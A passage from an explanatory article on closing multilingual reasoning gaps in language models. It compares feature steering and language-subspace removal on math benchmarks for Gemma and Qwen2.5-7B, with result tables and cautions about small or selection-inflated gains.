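| None | Each language | 48.2% | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| Chosen features added | Each language | 49.2% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| Random features added | Each language | 47.8% | 46.8% | 52.3% |
| Chosen features subtracted | Each language | 46.6% | 47.3% | 47.0% |
| Chosen features suppressed | English | 54.0% | 50.2% | 52.1% |
| Random features suppressed | English | 55.2% | 55.1% | 55.5% |

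The Korean results are the most convincing. The chosen features helped and random ones hurt, and suppressing the chosen ones did much more damage in English. In Vietnamese, random features helped slightly more than the chosen ones, so the gain there may have little to do with reasoning. The gains are also small, between 3 and 11 of the 311 problems. Song and colleagues chose the features using answers from the same benchmarks, which may make steering look more effective than it would be on new problems.

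If the effect is real, Gemma already had some of the ability it needed but wasn't using it fully. In a sample of 28 features chosen for Korean, 25 were active in both English and Korean, typically more weakly in Korean. One feature, which responds to the Korean word for "need", had a peak activation of 28.0 in Korean and 63.6 in English.

Steering did far less for Qwen2.5-7B, which had a much larger gap. Its Swahili score rose from 15.2% to 19.6%, closing only 6% of the 80-point gap. Boosting features for quantity or equality can't supply the meaning of a Swahili word the model never learned. Steering left about three-quarters of Gemma's Swahili gap, and the experiment can't show how much of the rest comes from ability the model lacks and how much from ability a better method could activate.

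### Removing the language from the activations

Another approach is to take language-related information out of the middle layers, on the theory that it interferes with reasoning the languages share, and strengthen it again near the output. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this on MGSM. They compared activations for the same problems in 11 languages to find a language subspace, a small set of directions along which the activations differ between languages. If the columns of $U$ are those directions, this formula removes part of the language component from the activations $h$:

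$$h' = h - \lambda U U^{\top} h$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes the whole component. Even then, a simple classifier trained on the edited activations identified the language more than 99.7% of the time, so the subspace held only part of the information about language.

They then tried 37 versions of the edit on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the version with the highest accuracy and the one that gave the most answers that were both correct and in the language of the question:

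| Version | Correct | In the question's language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Highest accuracy | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| Most answers meeting both conditions | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The most accurate version gained about 3 points, but nearly a fifth of its responses were in the wrong language. Only one version increased the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language, by 1.6 points. Part of that gain may be luck, since it was the best of 37 versions.

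Punglia and colleagues raised accuracy by a similar amount without editing the activations. They left the problem in its original language but replaced the solved examples in the prompt with Chinese ones. Across nine languages, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by 3.4 points, but the model almost stopped answering in the language of the question. Editing activations may therefore raise accuracy by pushing the model into a stronger language rather than by improving its reasoning in the original one.

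A model can sometimes benefit from English examples while still answering in the language of the question. When GLM-Z1-9B, a Chinese reasoning model, received English examples along with an instruction to answer in the question's language, its accuracy rose from 70.8% to 74.6%, and the share of responses in the right language rose from 94.5% to 97.0%.
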